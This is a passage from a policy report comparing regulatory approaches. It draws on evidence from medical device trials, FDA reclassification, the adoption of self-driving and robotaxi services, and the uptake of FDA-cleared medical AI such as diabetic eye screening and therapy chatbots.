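where a reflects how much stents differ in the first place, b is the information from European tests and c is the information from one month of an American-style trial. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, the working paper that they revised until 2018, put these at about 10.3, 18.8 and 1.6. Uncertainty is then 0.31 with no tests at all, 0.19 after the European tests, 0.14 after another year of trials and 0.12 after a second year. The second year adds half as much as the first, while the cost of waiting does not shrink in the same way. Trials should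 stop when another month of information is worth less than another month of access.

By the published estimate, total surplus (the benefit to patients plus makers' profits after trial costs) is highest when trials last at least 16 to 17 months longer than the European rules required. Trials of that length would have raised Europe's total surplus by 3–7%. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. I would not rely heavily on the exact number of months.

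In the 2018 draft, the minimum was six months and the gain was 5–8%. Modeled surplus changes little over a wide range of lengths near the optimum, so the ranking of the two systems is more robust than the exact optimum.

Some testing also makes the market bigger. By the working paper's estimate, doctors would implant stents in about 12.5% of examined patients if no stent had been tested, compared with 24% after the European tests. The estimate holds prices and the range of products fixed, and it extrapolates beyond the data because no stent went on sale untested. It still supports the commercial argument for certification, at least where the buyers are cautious experts.

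Europe's lighter rules worked as well as they did partly because America's were stricter. Grennan and Town estimate that if American testing had dropped to the European level, European surplus would have fallen by 6.4%, because European doctors would have lost the American trial results they were getting for free.

The estimated rate at which European doctors learned about stents from ordinary use was about zero, probably because nobody systematically recorded how patients with each stent fared. If post-market surveillance had been free and as informative as trials, surplus would have been 15–18% higher, since patients could have received new stents early while doctors still learned which ones were good. That is an upper limit, but it shows how much the case for early release depends on someone collecting the results.

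The comparison doesn't measure the effect of basic safety checks, which both systems required. For devices other than stents, the evidence on safety is mixed. Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls between devices on the US and European markets. The FDA responded with 12 devices that had been approved in Europe but not in the United States. Four of them had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's test of effectiveness. The FDA chose these cases itself, so they can't show how often devices approved in Europe cause harm.

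Makers might also test voluntarily, because cautious buyers prefer proven products. Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck (2024), in *Regulating New Product Testing*, added voluntary testing to a model of two competing firms based on the stent data. With no rule, the market in the model reaches about 63% of the welfare that an ideal planner could achieve. Requiring a minimum amount of testing before sale raises this to 93%. Approving products only if their results meet a quality standard, which may be closer to what the FDA does, raises it to 78%. A promising product needs few tests to meet the standard, so this rule does least to increase testing of the products that most patients will use.

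In Figueroa and colleagues' model, evidence of harm only led to fines, whereas here test results help sell the product. Developers are therefore likely to test for what their buyers care about and neglect harm to other people.

### The first applicant pays more

Regulators are often slow to approve the first product of a new kind. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compares the first device of each type with later ones in American approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first devices spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in approval, which implies roughly 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. By Stern's rough estimate, the extra wait costs a firm more than 7% of what it spends getting a new high-risk device approved and on sale.

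Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Guidelines specify what an applicant should measure and submit, which a pioneer has to work out with the reviewers during the review. Later firms get this information for free, so the first firm covers part of their approval costs.

Some of the time saved after the FDA publishes a guideline might have been saved without it, because the agency chooses when to publish and may wait until it understands a type of device well. The comparison also covers only devices that were eventually approved, as Stern (2013) notes. If pioneers gave up more often than followers, their true disadvantage was larger than 7.2 months.

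Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that early movers have an advantage in approval. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern says the results differ because drugs are fairly alike and have been regulated for decades, while devices vary far more and have a shorter history with the FDA. The first drug of a new kind therefore goes through a familiar procedure.

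Being first can still be profitable. Stern said pioneers "absolutely" gain from having the market to themselves. If a follower waits for the pioneer's approval before applying, the pioneer has the market to itself for about 21 months, which may well be worth more than the delay cost. A follower that applies while the pioneer is still under review can make that lead very short. Small firms are less often pioneers in new device markets, which Stern considers consistent with delay being harder to bear for firms short of money.

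### When the FDA loosened its rules

Makers of Class III devices generally need premarket approval, while Class II devices usually go through the 510(k) route. Makers of Class I devices mostly just register their factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of getting through the FDA was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device down a class. Twelve types, including some soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II. Another 56, such as ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I. Rogers estimated the effect as

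effect = change in the reclassified types − change in comparable types over the same years

Rogers chose the comparable types in three ways: by similar past figures, by similar medical use, and by later reclassification. In the ten years before a change, the two groups followed similar paths. Companies found it hard to predict when a change would come. The FDA took nearly a decade to reclassify contact lenses, for example.

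| Outcome | Class III to II (lighter review) | Class II to I (no review) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No consistent change, with a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

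The 600% increase started from a small base. Before the change, each device type attracted about one new firm every ten years, and afterwards about seven. The firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. This fits Stern's finding that much of the burden comes from not knowing the procedure. To check whether the newcomers were old companies under new names, Rogers looked up 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary.

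The price results are the least reliable. Rogers had no record of what hospitals paid for the devices and used payments for outpatient procedures instead. A language model matched device types to procedures, but only for 15 of the types that moved to Class I and three of those that moved to Class II. When Rogers used matches by professional medical coders, the 32% fall shrank to about 13%. An earlier version, in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023), reported a 40% fall for devices that moved from Class III to II, based on one university hospital system. The newer version finds no clear change for that group.

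### Why fewer people were hurt

Surprisingly, serious harm fell after the FDA stopped reviewing devices. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the maker of a Class II device considerable protection in court when an injured patient sued. The maker of a Class I device had no such clearance, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. Makers of devices that moved from Class III to Class II kept the protection, and those devices did not become safer.

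Two further results support this. Harm fell more for large firms' devices than for those of small firms, which can go bankrupt before paying full damages. Rogers also found no change in safety when the FDA deregulated more devices in 2015, after the legal protection had ended. Patents that mentioned safety also became about twice as likely after a move to Class I. In Henry and colleagues' model, liability and authorization can partly replace each other, and this looks like a real example.

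Most of the safety figures are counts of reported events, which could fall because people use a device less or stop reporting. Rogers found a similar decline per procedure for the 15 types with usage data, and argues that the FDA enforces reporting strictly. Deaths were rare, at about 0.2 per device type per year, so the estimated fall of 40–70% is only suggestive. The FDA had also picked types with few harm reports, so the result does not apply to dangerous devices. This selection probably didn't create the result, since a type with few reports partly by luck would tend to get more later.

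After reclassification, serious events rose as a share of all reports for newer device types and fell for older ones. The change from a rise to a fall came at about 30 years on the market for devices moved from Class III to II, and 63 years for those moved from II to I. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered points, but they suggest that loosening the rules is safer once people know how a product fails.

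### What carries over to AI

A stent on sale in 2010 was the same stent that had gone through the trial. AI software may have changed several times since its approval, so its certificate may cover a version that nobody uses any more. In the stent model, an extra year of trials reduces uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.14. If an update then shifted the product's quality up or down by a random amount, typically about 0.12 (a little over a third of the spread between stents), uncertainty would return to 0.19, cancelling the gain from the extra year. Small, well-understood updates would add much less uncertainty.

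Long trials are less suitable for software that changes often than a test the developer can repeat cheaply on every version. The FDA's predetermined change control plans partly follow this approach, though the agency does not examine each new version itself. A company can also withdraw a bad version of its software overnight, which it cannot do with a stent already in a patient.

The finding that nobody learned from use may not hold for AI, because software can record what it does. A car's computer usually detects a crash. But developers of software that reads scans don't find out whether a patient had cancer unless the hospital reports back, and chatbot developers rarely find out whether the chatbot's advice did any harm. They would therefore learn much less from releasing these products early than they might expect from the number of users.

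Heart specialists follow trial results closely and changed their choice of stents when the results came in. Most people who buy a car or open a chatbot do not read safety studies, so test results would probably affect those markets less. Stents also can harm only the patients who receive them, whereas a driving system can hit a pedestrian, so the best amount of testing for stents does not account for harm to bystanders.

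Stern's result probably carries over best to AI. The procedure for adaptive AI is still unsettled, so the first applicants are likely to pay for working it out. This gives companies another reason to avoid review, where they can, by describing their products more modestly. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* takes Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear applications and applies it to medical software in Europe. It lists lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entry, especially for start-ups. Stern's remedy, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, is timely guidance and better communication from the regulator. That would cut the first applicants' costs without lowering the standard.

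Europe tightened its device rules in 2017, partly by requiring more data before and after launch. Longer reviews use up patent time, because a patent keeps running while the maker waits for approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model of this effect, in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. Software developers depend less on patents, and the bigger problem for them may be that a product is out of date by the time it is approved.

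Rogers' results give the least support to releasing AI without review. Most AI products are only a few years old, far below the ages at which loosening the rules looked safe. The fall in injuries also seems to have come from firms that expected to pay for them. Carmakers whose customers are legally the drivers and start-ups with few assets have less to fear from liability. For small device makers, Rogers suggests compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake checks the product and sets conditions.

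## Adoption of driver assistance and robotaxis

Tesla released its driver-assistance software early and has 1.74 million paying users. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had a more advanced kind of system certified before release, and both are now withdrawing it. In driverless taxis, the more cautious company, Alphabet's Waymo, is ahead. It tested for years, opened one city at a time, and drives about seven times as many driverless miles a week as Tesla's rival service.

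### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Drive Pilot worked only in a narrow set of conditions. In Germany it ran on approved motorways in good weather, at up to 60 km/h at first and later at up to 95 km/h. S&P Global, a market research company, puts the price of such a system at €6,000 to €7,000. Mercedes brought Drive Pilot to the United States in late 2023, on the S-Class saloon and the electric EQS. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it worked there only on parts of some highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, and where the car could read the lane markings. Customers bought the hardware with the car and then paid $2,500 a year.

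The narrow conditions made the system expensive for what it did. A driver who spent half an hour of every working day in traffic that met all these conditions could look away from the road for about 115 hours a year, at nearly $22 an hour. At ten minutes a day, the price was about $65 an hour.

In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the updated S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. A Mercedes spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the company didn't want to offer a system of little benefit to customers when it expected a much better one within two or three years. Mercedes also told the trade publication WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state in the United States was complex. The company is instead selling MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that can handle city streets.

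BMW sold a similar Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, on its 7 Series but is dropping it from the car's 2026 update. Joachim Post, the company's head of development, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. BMW's newer Level 2 system allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h and, according to S&P Global, costs much less. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing cost, difficult validation and limited customer interest.

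Regulation doesn't fully explain the low speeds. The United Nations rule behind Drive Pilot's approval now allows 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, and Germany has adopted the change, but Drive Pilot stayed at 95 km/h. To raise the speed, a manufacturer has to prove that its system can still react in time, and it takes on the risk of worse crashes. S&P Global calls demand weak but doesn't give the number of buyers or the hours they used the system, which would help show whether owners disliked the product or seldom had a chance to use it.

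### Tesla's supervised software

Tesla released Full Self-Driving to its first American customers in October 2020. By the end of September 2026 it had 1.74 million active users who had bought the software or subscribed to it, not counting free trials. That was 67% more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese newspaper's report on Tesla's results, *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026). Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, so roughly one in six has the paid software. The share is higher among cars that could use the software, because many of the 10 million are off the road or in countries that don't allow it.

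More than 75% of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter came with driver assistance software, up nearly 20 percentage points from the second. A jump that large in three months probably has more to do with how Tesla packages and sells the software than with a sudden rise in drivers' confidence.

Tesla cut the price of its American subscription from $199 to $99 a month in April 2024. At that price, a year's subscription costs less than half of Drive Pilot's $2,500, and the software works on almost any road.

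Distance driven indicates whether customers use the software they paid for. By October 2026, authorities in nine EU countries had approved it, and more than 100,000 users in Europe had driven over 160 million km with it. That is an average of about 1,600 km each, though some had only had the software for weeks. Worldwide, users have driven billions of miles with it.

Early release has not brought Tesla more car buyers lately. The company delivered 2% fewer cars in the third quarter than a year earlier, and its net profit fell by 43%. However, Tesla attributes part of a rise in its profit margin on cars to software subscriptions.

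Early customers also bought the software on the promise that it would improve. On its October earnings call, Tesla promised to bring software that needs no supervision to customers' cars in 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped one of shareholders' most popular questions on the same call, about upgrades for cars with an older computer.

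### Level 2 in China

In China, more than 60% of new passenger cars sold in the first seven months of 2025 had Level 2 systems, according to the industry ministry. That figure includes simple systems that only keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance, so it isn't comparable with Tesla's count of paying users. In early 2025 BYD, the largest Chinese carmaker, began fitting its system to nearly all its models at no extra charge, including cars that cost about $10,000.

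S&P Global reports that China bans hands-free driving at Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 3 customer there would still have to hold the wheel, which removes much of the reason to pay more. Tesla's head start in America hasn't carried over to China. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in October that Chinese carmakers compete fiercely in driving software and that Tesla had not yet established a lead. Tesla was still seeking wider approval from Chinese regulators.

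### How Waymo opens a city

A driverless taxi has no driver to correct its mistakes. Waymo opens a new city in roughly this order:

1. It maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes these as the company's first steps there.
2. It conducts its own safety review before the cars drive with nobody at the wheel. In California it also needs the state permits that an earlier section describes.
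3. It offers rides to selected users of its app.
4. It opens the service to everyone.
5. It widens the area and adds harder places, such as airports and freeways.

This is staged release, with a regulator checking some of the steps in California and the checks left largely to Waymo in most other places. Waymo follows a similar order in Texas and Florida, which have required less of robotaxi companies, so its caution is at least partly its own policy. The stages are also getting shorter. Waymo opened to selected riders in San Antonio in February 2026 and to everyone in October, but it opened to everyone in Tampa and San Diego about six weeks after launching there in September.

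| Date | Paid rides a week | Area served |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Over 50,000 | 3 metropolitan areas |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | 6 metropolitan areas |
| October 2026 | Over 500,000 | 15 cities |

The first figure comes from Waymo's *Expanding destinations for San Francisco and Los Angeles riders* (2024), the second from WNAX's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, and the third from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Rides grew eightfold in the first 18 months and by about a quarter in the next eight months, even though Waymo more than doubled the number of places it served. Service in new cities starts small. Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but it had reached only half a million in late October, so the target looks out of reach.

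Stumpf puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars, which works out to roughly 18 rides per car per day, and cites a report that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Most of the cars are in a few places. In September, the San Francisco area had more than 1,200 and Los Angeles more than 900, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month nationwide is probably much too high, because it starts from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco area, more than the monthly average for all of California in July and August.

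California publishes the best data because its Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous peak in April. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. Of those third-quarter miles, 47.9% had no rider aboard. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that Waymo added cars faster than demand for rides grew.

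The expansion is expensive. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. A company without a parent as wealthy as Alphabet might not have survived the years of testing, so Waymo's lead doesn't show that a typical developer would do well with the same strategy.

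### Tesla's robotaxis and Zoox

Tesla's taxi service has also grown in steps. It started in Austin in 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, took nearly a year to expand there from 20 square miles to about 245, and reached Dallas and Houston in April 2026. The figures below are from different dates and come from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*; the news site Electrek (2026); and 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

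| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.90 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week, October) |
| Driverless miles in total | 271 million (end of June) | Nearly 2 million (end of September) |
| Fare per mile (May) | $1.36–1.43 | About $0.81 |
| Average wait (May) | 5.7 minutes | Over 15 minutes |

Waymo's weekly lead is probably more than sevenfold, because these figures are for Tesla's best week in October and Waymo's average week in the spring, and Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% after the spring. Musk declared victory in Austin, where Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in the week to 18 October and Waymo had averaged about 406,000 a week in the spring. The two services may well be close in that city, despite Waymo's early arrival, and Tesla's mileage there had risen by 30% in a week.

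A company can double its mileage without carrying more passengers if half of the new total is driven empty. Comparing paid trips per week would therefore settle the Austin question better.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, is much smaller. In spring 2026 it was running pilots in Las Vegas and San Francisco and planned to start testing in Austin and Miami, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Its rides were free when it opened in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox needed a federal exemption from standards written for cars with those controls before it could charge fares. Waymo avoided this form of certification by converting ordinary cars.

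The comparison also leaves out Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped running robotaxis after a crash in 2023. A few months before that crash, Cruise would have ranked second in the market.

### Testing the explanations

The two contests differ in several ways at once.

| | Approval before customers used it | Driver must supervise | Works on most roads | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
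| Drive Pilot | Yes | No | No | Withdrawn from the 2026 S-Class |
| Tesla's supervised software, US | No | Yes | Yes | Most of the 1.74 million users |
| Tesla's supervised software, Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 100,000 users |
| Waymo | In California | No | No | Over 500,000 rides a week |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Not in Texas at launch | No, once the monitor leaves | No | 558,000 miles in its best week |

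Approval itself doesn't seem to put customers off. Tesla's software gained more than 100,000 European users soon after the first authorities approved it. But the approval process delayed access, and Americans had already been using the software for more than five years. Europeans got a version already trained on American driving, much as European doctors once got the results of American stent trials without having to run them. The European figure is therefore a favorable test of certification.

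The presence of a human driver probably explains the most. Comparing Tesla's supervised and unsupervised systems keeps the brand, the cameras and the engineering culture roughly constant. Tesla could offer its supervised software to customers almost anywhere in America, and they drove billions of miles with it. Its unsupervised system had covered only about 2 million miles six years after the beta began, and was opening city by city, as Waymo does. A supervised system can make a dangerous mistake every few hundred miles and still be popular because the driver usually corrects it, but an unsupervised system that did the same would have to come off the road. Both companies therefore released in stages once they removed the driver.

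Waymo argues that trying to grow driver assistance into full self-driving is a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla's slow start fits that view, but its rapid growth in Austin this autumn counts against it.

Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. They can get a car moving again, but that is different from a driver braking before a crash.

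The effect of liability on adoption is harder to judge. S&P Global treats it as the main reason Level 3 stalled, since the manufacturer becomes responsible while the system is driving. In Germany, though, the car's insurer pays first. Waymo is responsible for nearly all of its driving and still leads its market, so liability doesn't prevent adoption by itself. But Waymo owns and maintains its cars, decides where they go, and earns a fare on every trip. Mercedes would have carried the risk for years in cars it had already sold, in return for a fixed fee.

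In May 2026, most of Tesla's taxi rides still had a safety driver aboard. The drivers could catch errors, but Tesla employed them and would still be a natural target for claims after a crash. If liability had been holding the service back, the safety drivers would have helped much less than they did. This suggests that catching errors matters more than who pays for them, though the evidence comes from one small service.

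The manufacturer's liability also helps explain why Drive Pilot's conditions were so narrow. A company that will pay for crashes has good reason to let its system run only in slow traffic and fine weather. Sales figures alone can't separate the effect of liability from that of the narrow conditions, because every Level 3 car on sale in Europe or America had both.

Waymo's service provides some evidence on how operating conditions affect adoption. The company stopped using freeways in spring 2026 and resumed at the end of July. California rides fell from a weekly peak of about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. The fare system, the sensors and the company's liability stayed much the same. The freeway pause may therefore have reduced rides by as much as a fifth, though the real effect is probably smaller because summer holidays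 and a growing fleet also affected the numbers.

Waymo would have survived losing a fifth of its rides, which suggests that the type of product matters too. A taxi passenger needs the service to cover only one trip and can call another car for the rest, but a car owner pays for Level 3 all year even though it works only on some roads.

The evidence on how price affects adoption is mixed. Among private cars, the cheaper system was adopted more widely. Among robotaxis, Tesla charges about 40% less per mile than Waymo but carries far fewer people. However, Tesla had only about 44 driverless cars in Austin in May, so many customers who wanted the lower fare would have had to wait for a ride. Measuring the effect of price would require data on how demand changed when one of these companies changed only its price.

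Sensor cost alone doesn't predict the winner. Drive Pilot and Waymo both use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but had opposite results. Tesla uses cameras without lidar, and it leads in driver assistance but trails in robotaxis. Cost matters less in a taxi because many customers share it. If Waymo's extra equipment cost a hypothetical $50,000 per car and lasted five years, it would add about $1.50 to the cost of each ride at the current rate of use. The same equipment in a private car would sit idle for most of the day.

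Mercedes also had a supply problem. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it ended its contract with Luminar, which made Drive Pilot's lidar, because Luminar had not met the terms. Reports differ on whether the replacement system includes lidar. WardsAuto says it does, while Dnistran and Jacobs list only cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. If WardsAuto is right, lidar's cost can't have been the main reason for dropping Level 3. The change would then save money mostly on the backup steering, braking and power systems that Level 3 requires.

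Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, which may provide a clearer test of why Drive Pilot failed. The buyers, brand and liability would be similar, but drivers could use the new system on an open motorway. Strong sales would suggest that Drive Pilot's narrow operating conditions were the main problem. Weak sales at a moderate price would suggest that few drivers will pay much to look away from the road when cheaper software already does most of the driving.

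## Adoption of medical AI with and without approval

American hospitals and clinics could choose from 1,614 FDA-authorized AI devices in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The FDA added 335 devices to its list in 2025, up from 18 in 2016. Nearly all the devices on the list, 1,553, came through the 510(k) route, and only 21 went through premarket approval.

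The list gives only a rough count of products. Its latest decision dates from 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, and the FDA warns that the list is incomplete. A product can also appear more than once, because a changed version that needs a new clearance gets its own entry.

As far as insurance records show, doctors regularly use only a few approved medical AI devices, while millions of people use medical AI that no regulator has reviewed. Approval explains some of this gap, but who pays for a product and who benefits from it seem to matter at least as much.

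### What insurance claims show

American doctors bill insurers with a code for each procedure, and some codes cover only services that use AI. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, searched 16 billion claims from 2015 to mid-2023 and found 16 AI procedures with their own codes. Only four had more than 1,000 claims. Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan had 67,306, and automated tests for diabetic eye disease had 15,097. Two procedures had one claim each and two had none. Half of the codes were about a year old or less, which explains some of the low counts.

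*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Only 8,272 of them, about one in 1,900, had received one of the AI services on the list. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but the heart analysis accounted for three quarters of the total. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that the number of patients receiving AI-enabled care on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65, rose by nearly 4,000% over the same years, from a very low starting point.

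More recent figures come from a sample of claims held by Serif Health, a company that sells data on medical prices. *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026) reports that the number of patients in the sample receiving AI services rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. Only about 1,000 providers a month billed for these services, although more than 200,000 provider organizations had insurer contracts that set a price for at least some of them. A contract can list a price for a service the clinic has never offered, so the larger number reflects how ready insurers are to pay, not how many clinics own the software. It does suggest that the lack of a billing code is no longer the main obstacle for these particular services.

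Insurance claims miss much of the use of medical AI. Software that moves an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's queue often has no billing code of its own, so the hospital pays for it out of its budget and no claim appears. AI built into a scanner doesn't appear in claims either. Since most authorized devices are in radiology, claims give only a minimum for the share of the 1,614 authorized devices in use. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) states that even the most widely used AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit.

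Doctors may also have little reason to trust a device just because the FDA has cleared it. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, almost none of the cleared devices had been tested for their effect on patients. A 510(k) application compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate, which may itself have had little testing. European cardiologists had trial results when they chose stents, but buyers of most AI devices have none, so the adoption of these devices is weak evidence of how well rigorously certified ones would sell.

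### The diabetic-eye test

One AI device, IDx-DR, did go through a serious trial. It checks for damage that diabetes can cause to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage can eventually cause blindness, but treatment prevents most of the vision loss if a doctor catches the damage early. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the result. Digital Diagnostics makes the device, which is now called LumineticsCore. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist.

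In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics to test software that looks for eye disease in photographs. A specialist centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes, and the software's results were compared with those grades. The software found 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity), against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity), against a target of 82.5%. Both targets were set in advance. The software could read the photographs of 96.1% of patients.

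About 24% of the people in the trial had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, the software would flag about 208 who have it, miss 30, and refer 71 people without it to a specialist. In a clinic where only 10% have the disease, about half of the referrals would be false alarms. That rate is acceptable for a screening test if specialists have time to see the extra patients. According to Hunt and colleagues, ophthalmologists caught only 30–40% of cases in earlier studies that used the same strict standard. Abràmoff, a co-author of that paper, led the trial and founded the company, so he has a stake in the comparison.

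Payment took much longer than approval. The billing code for the test, 92229, took effect in January 2021, nearly three years after the FDA's decision. Medicare's national rate that year was $45.36, compared with $930.34 for the heart analysis. When Medicare set the rate, Digital Diagnostics said that "getting paid for innovation" is even harder than innovating. Clinics still get more for the test than for sending photographs to a human reader. AEYE Health, which sells a competing test, puts the 2025 averages at about $45–55 for the AI test and $17–18 for sending photographs to a human reader.

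A clinic that tested ten patients a week at the 2021 Medicare rate would take in about $23,600 a year, and one that tested two a week would take in under $5,000. Either clinic would have to pay for the camera, the staff's time and the maker's fee from that revenue. Financially, the test therefore makes most sense for large clinics with many diabetic patients.

Uptake of AI eye tests for diabetes patients has been poor. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a study of nearly five million diabetes patients at 62 American healthcare organizations, in which fewer than one in 1,000 had an AI eye test. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while use of the older method, sending photographs to a human reader, grew by 185%. Wu and colleagues found rapid growth in AI eye tests in a much larger claims database. The results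 may differ because the samples include different organizations. More than 80% of the AI tests in Hutton's account took place in the South, which suggests that a few health systems performed most of them.

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The maker also accepts liability by contract if the software gets a diagnosis wrong. Most American patients with diabetes have still never had the test, even though it also had a good trial and a permanent billing code.

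Some evidence suggests that the test helps where clinics do use it. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins, more of the patients at risk saw an eye specialist when their clinic used AI screening. This is an association, and clinics with the software may also have been better at following up referrals. Abràmoff is again a co-author.

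England's national screening programme, which used human readers, photographed the retinas of 2.2 million people in 2017–18, or 82.7% of those eligible, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the United States, fewer than two thirds of people with diabetes have a yearly eye examination. England had one organization that invited every patient and paid for the test. A more accurate or more thoroughly certified algorithm would not give American clinics such an organization.

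### Woebot, Kintsugi and Pear

Woebot was a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression. Its maker launched it on Facebook Messenger in 2017, offered it for free, and eventually reached about 1.5 million users and raised $123 million from investors. In 2021 the FDA gave the company's product for postpartum depression a Breakthrough designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation brings closer contact with the agency during review, but it isn't an authorization. The app closed on 30 June 2025 without FDA authorization.

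Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that founder Alison Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Those costs were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also published no guidance on how to test a product built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Darcy kept a team of nine to build a different product that would be outside the FDA's oversight.

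The rival explanation is that people no longer needed Woebot. Refractor's *Therapy shock* noted at the time that people were turning to ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Woebot's designers had worked with clinicians and tightly controlled what it could say, which made it safer for someone in distress but less flexible than a chatbot that could discuss anything.

The explanations fit together fairly well. No FDA rule forced Woebot to close the free app, which had been on the market for eight years without approval. But a free app earns nothing, and the company sought authorization for a product that insurers might pay for. Meanwhile, general chatbots became good enough to take its users. Monthly user numbers from before and after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 would show how much each cause contributed. A steep fall soon after the launch would point to competition, while steady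 use until the money ran out would support Darcy's explanation.

Another founder, Joe Braidwood, gave a different reason for leaving the same market. He closed the therapy app Yara after concluding that such chatbots were too dangerous for people with serious problems, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025).

Kintsugi's software listened to about 20 seconds of speech for signs of depression and anxiety. The company had no free app to compete with ChatGPT. It spent seven years and $30 million on the project. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) puts Kintsugi's regulatory spending at $16 million.

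Chang, in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, slides that Kintsugi's chief executive, Grace Chang, presented to an FDA committee, lists four formal meetings with the agency in four years, each an hour long:

- In 2022 they discussed which review route to use and what should count as the right answer.
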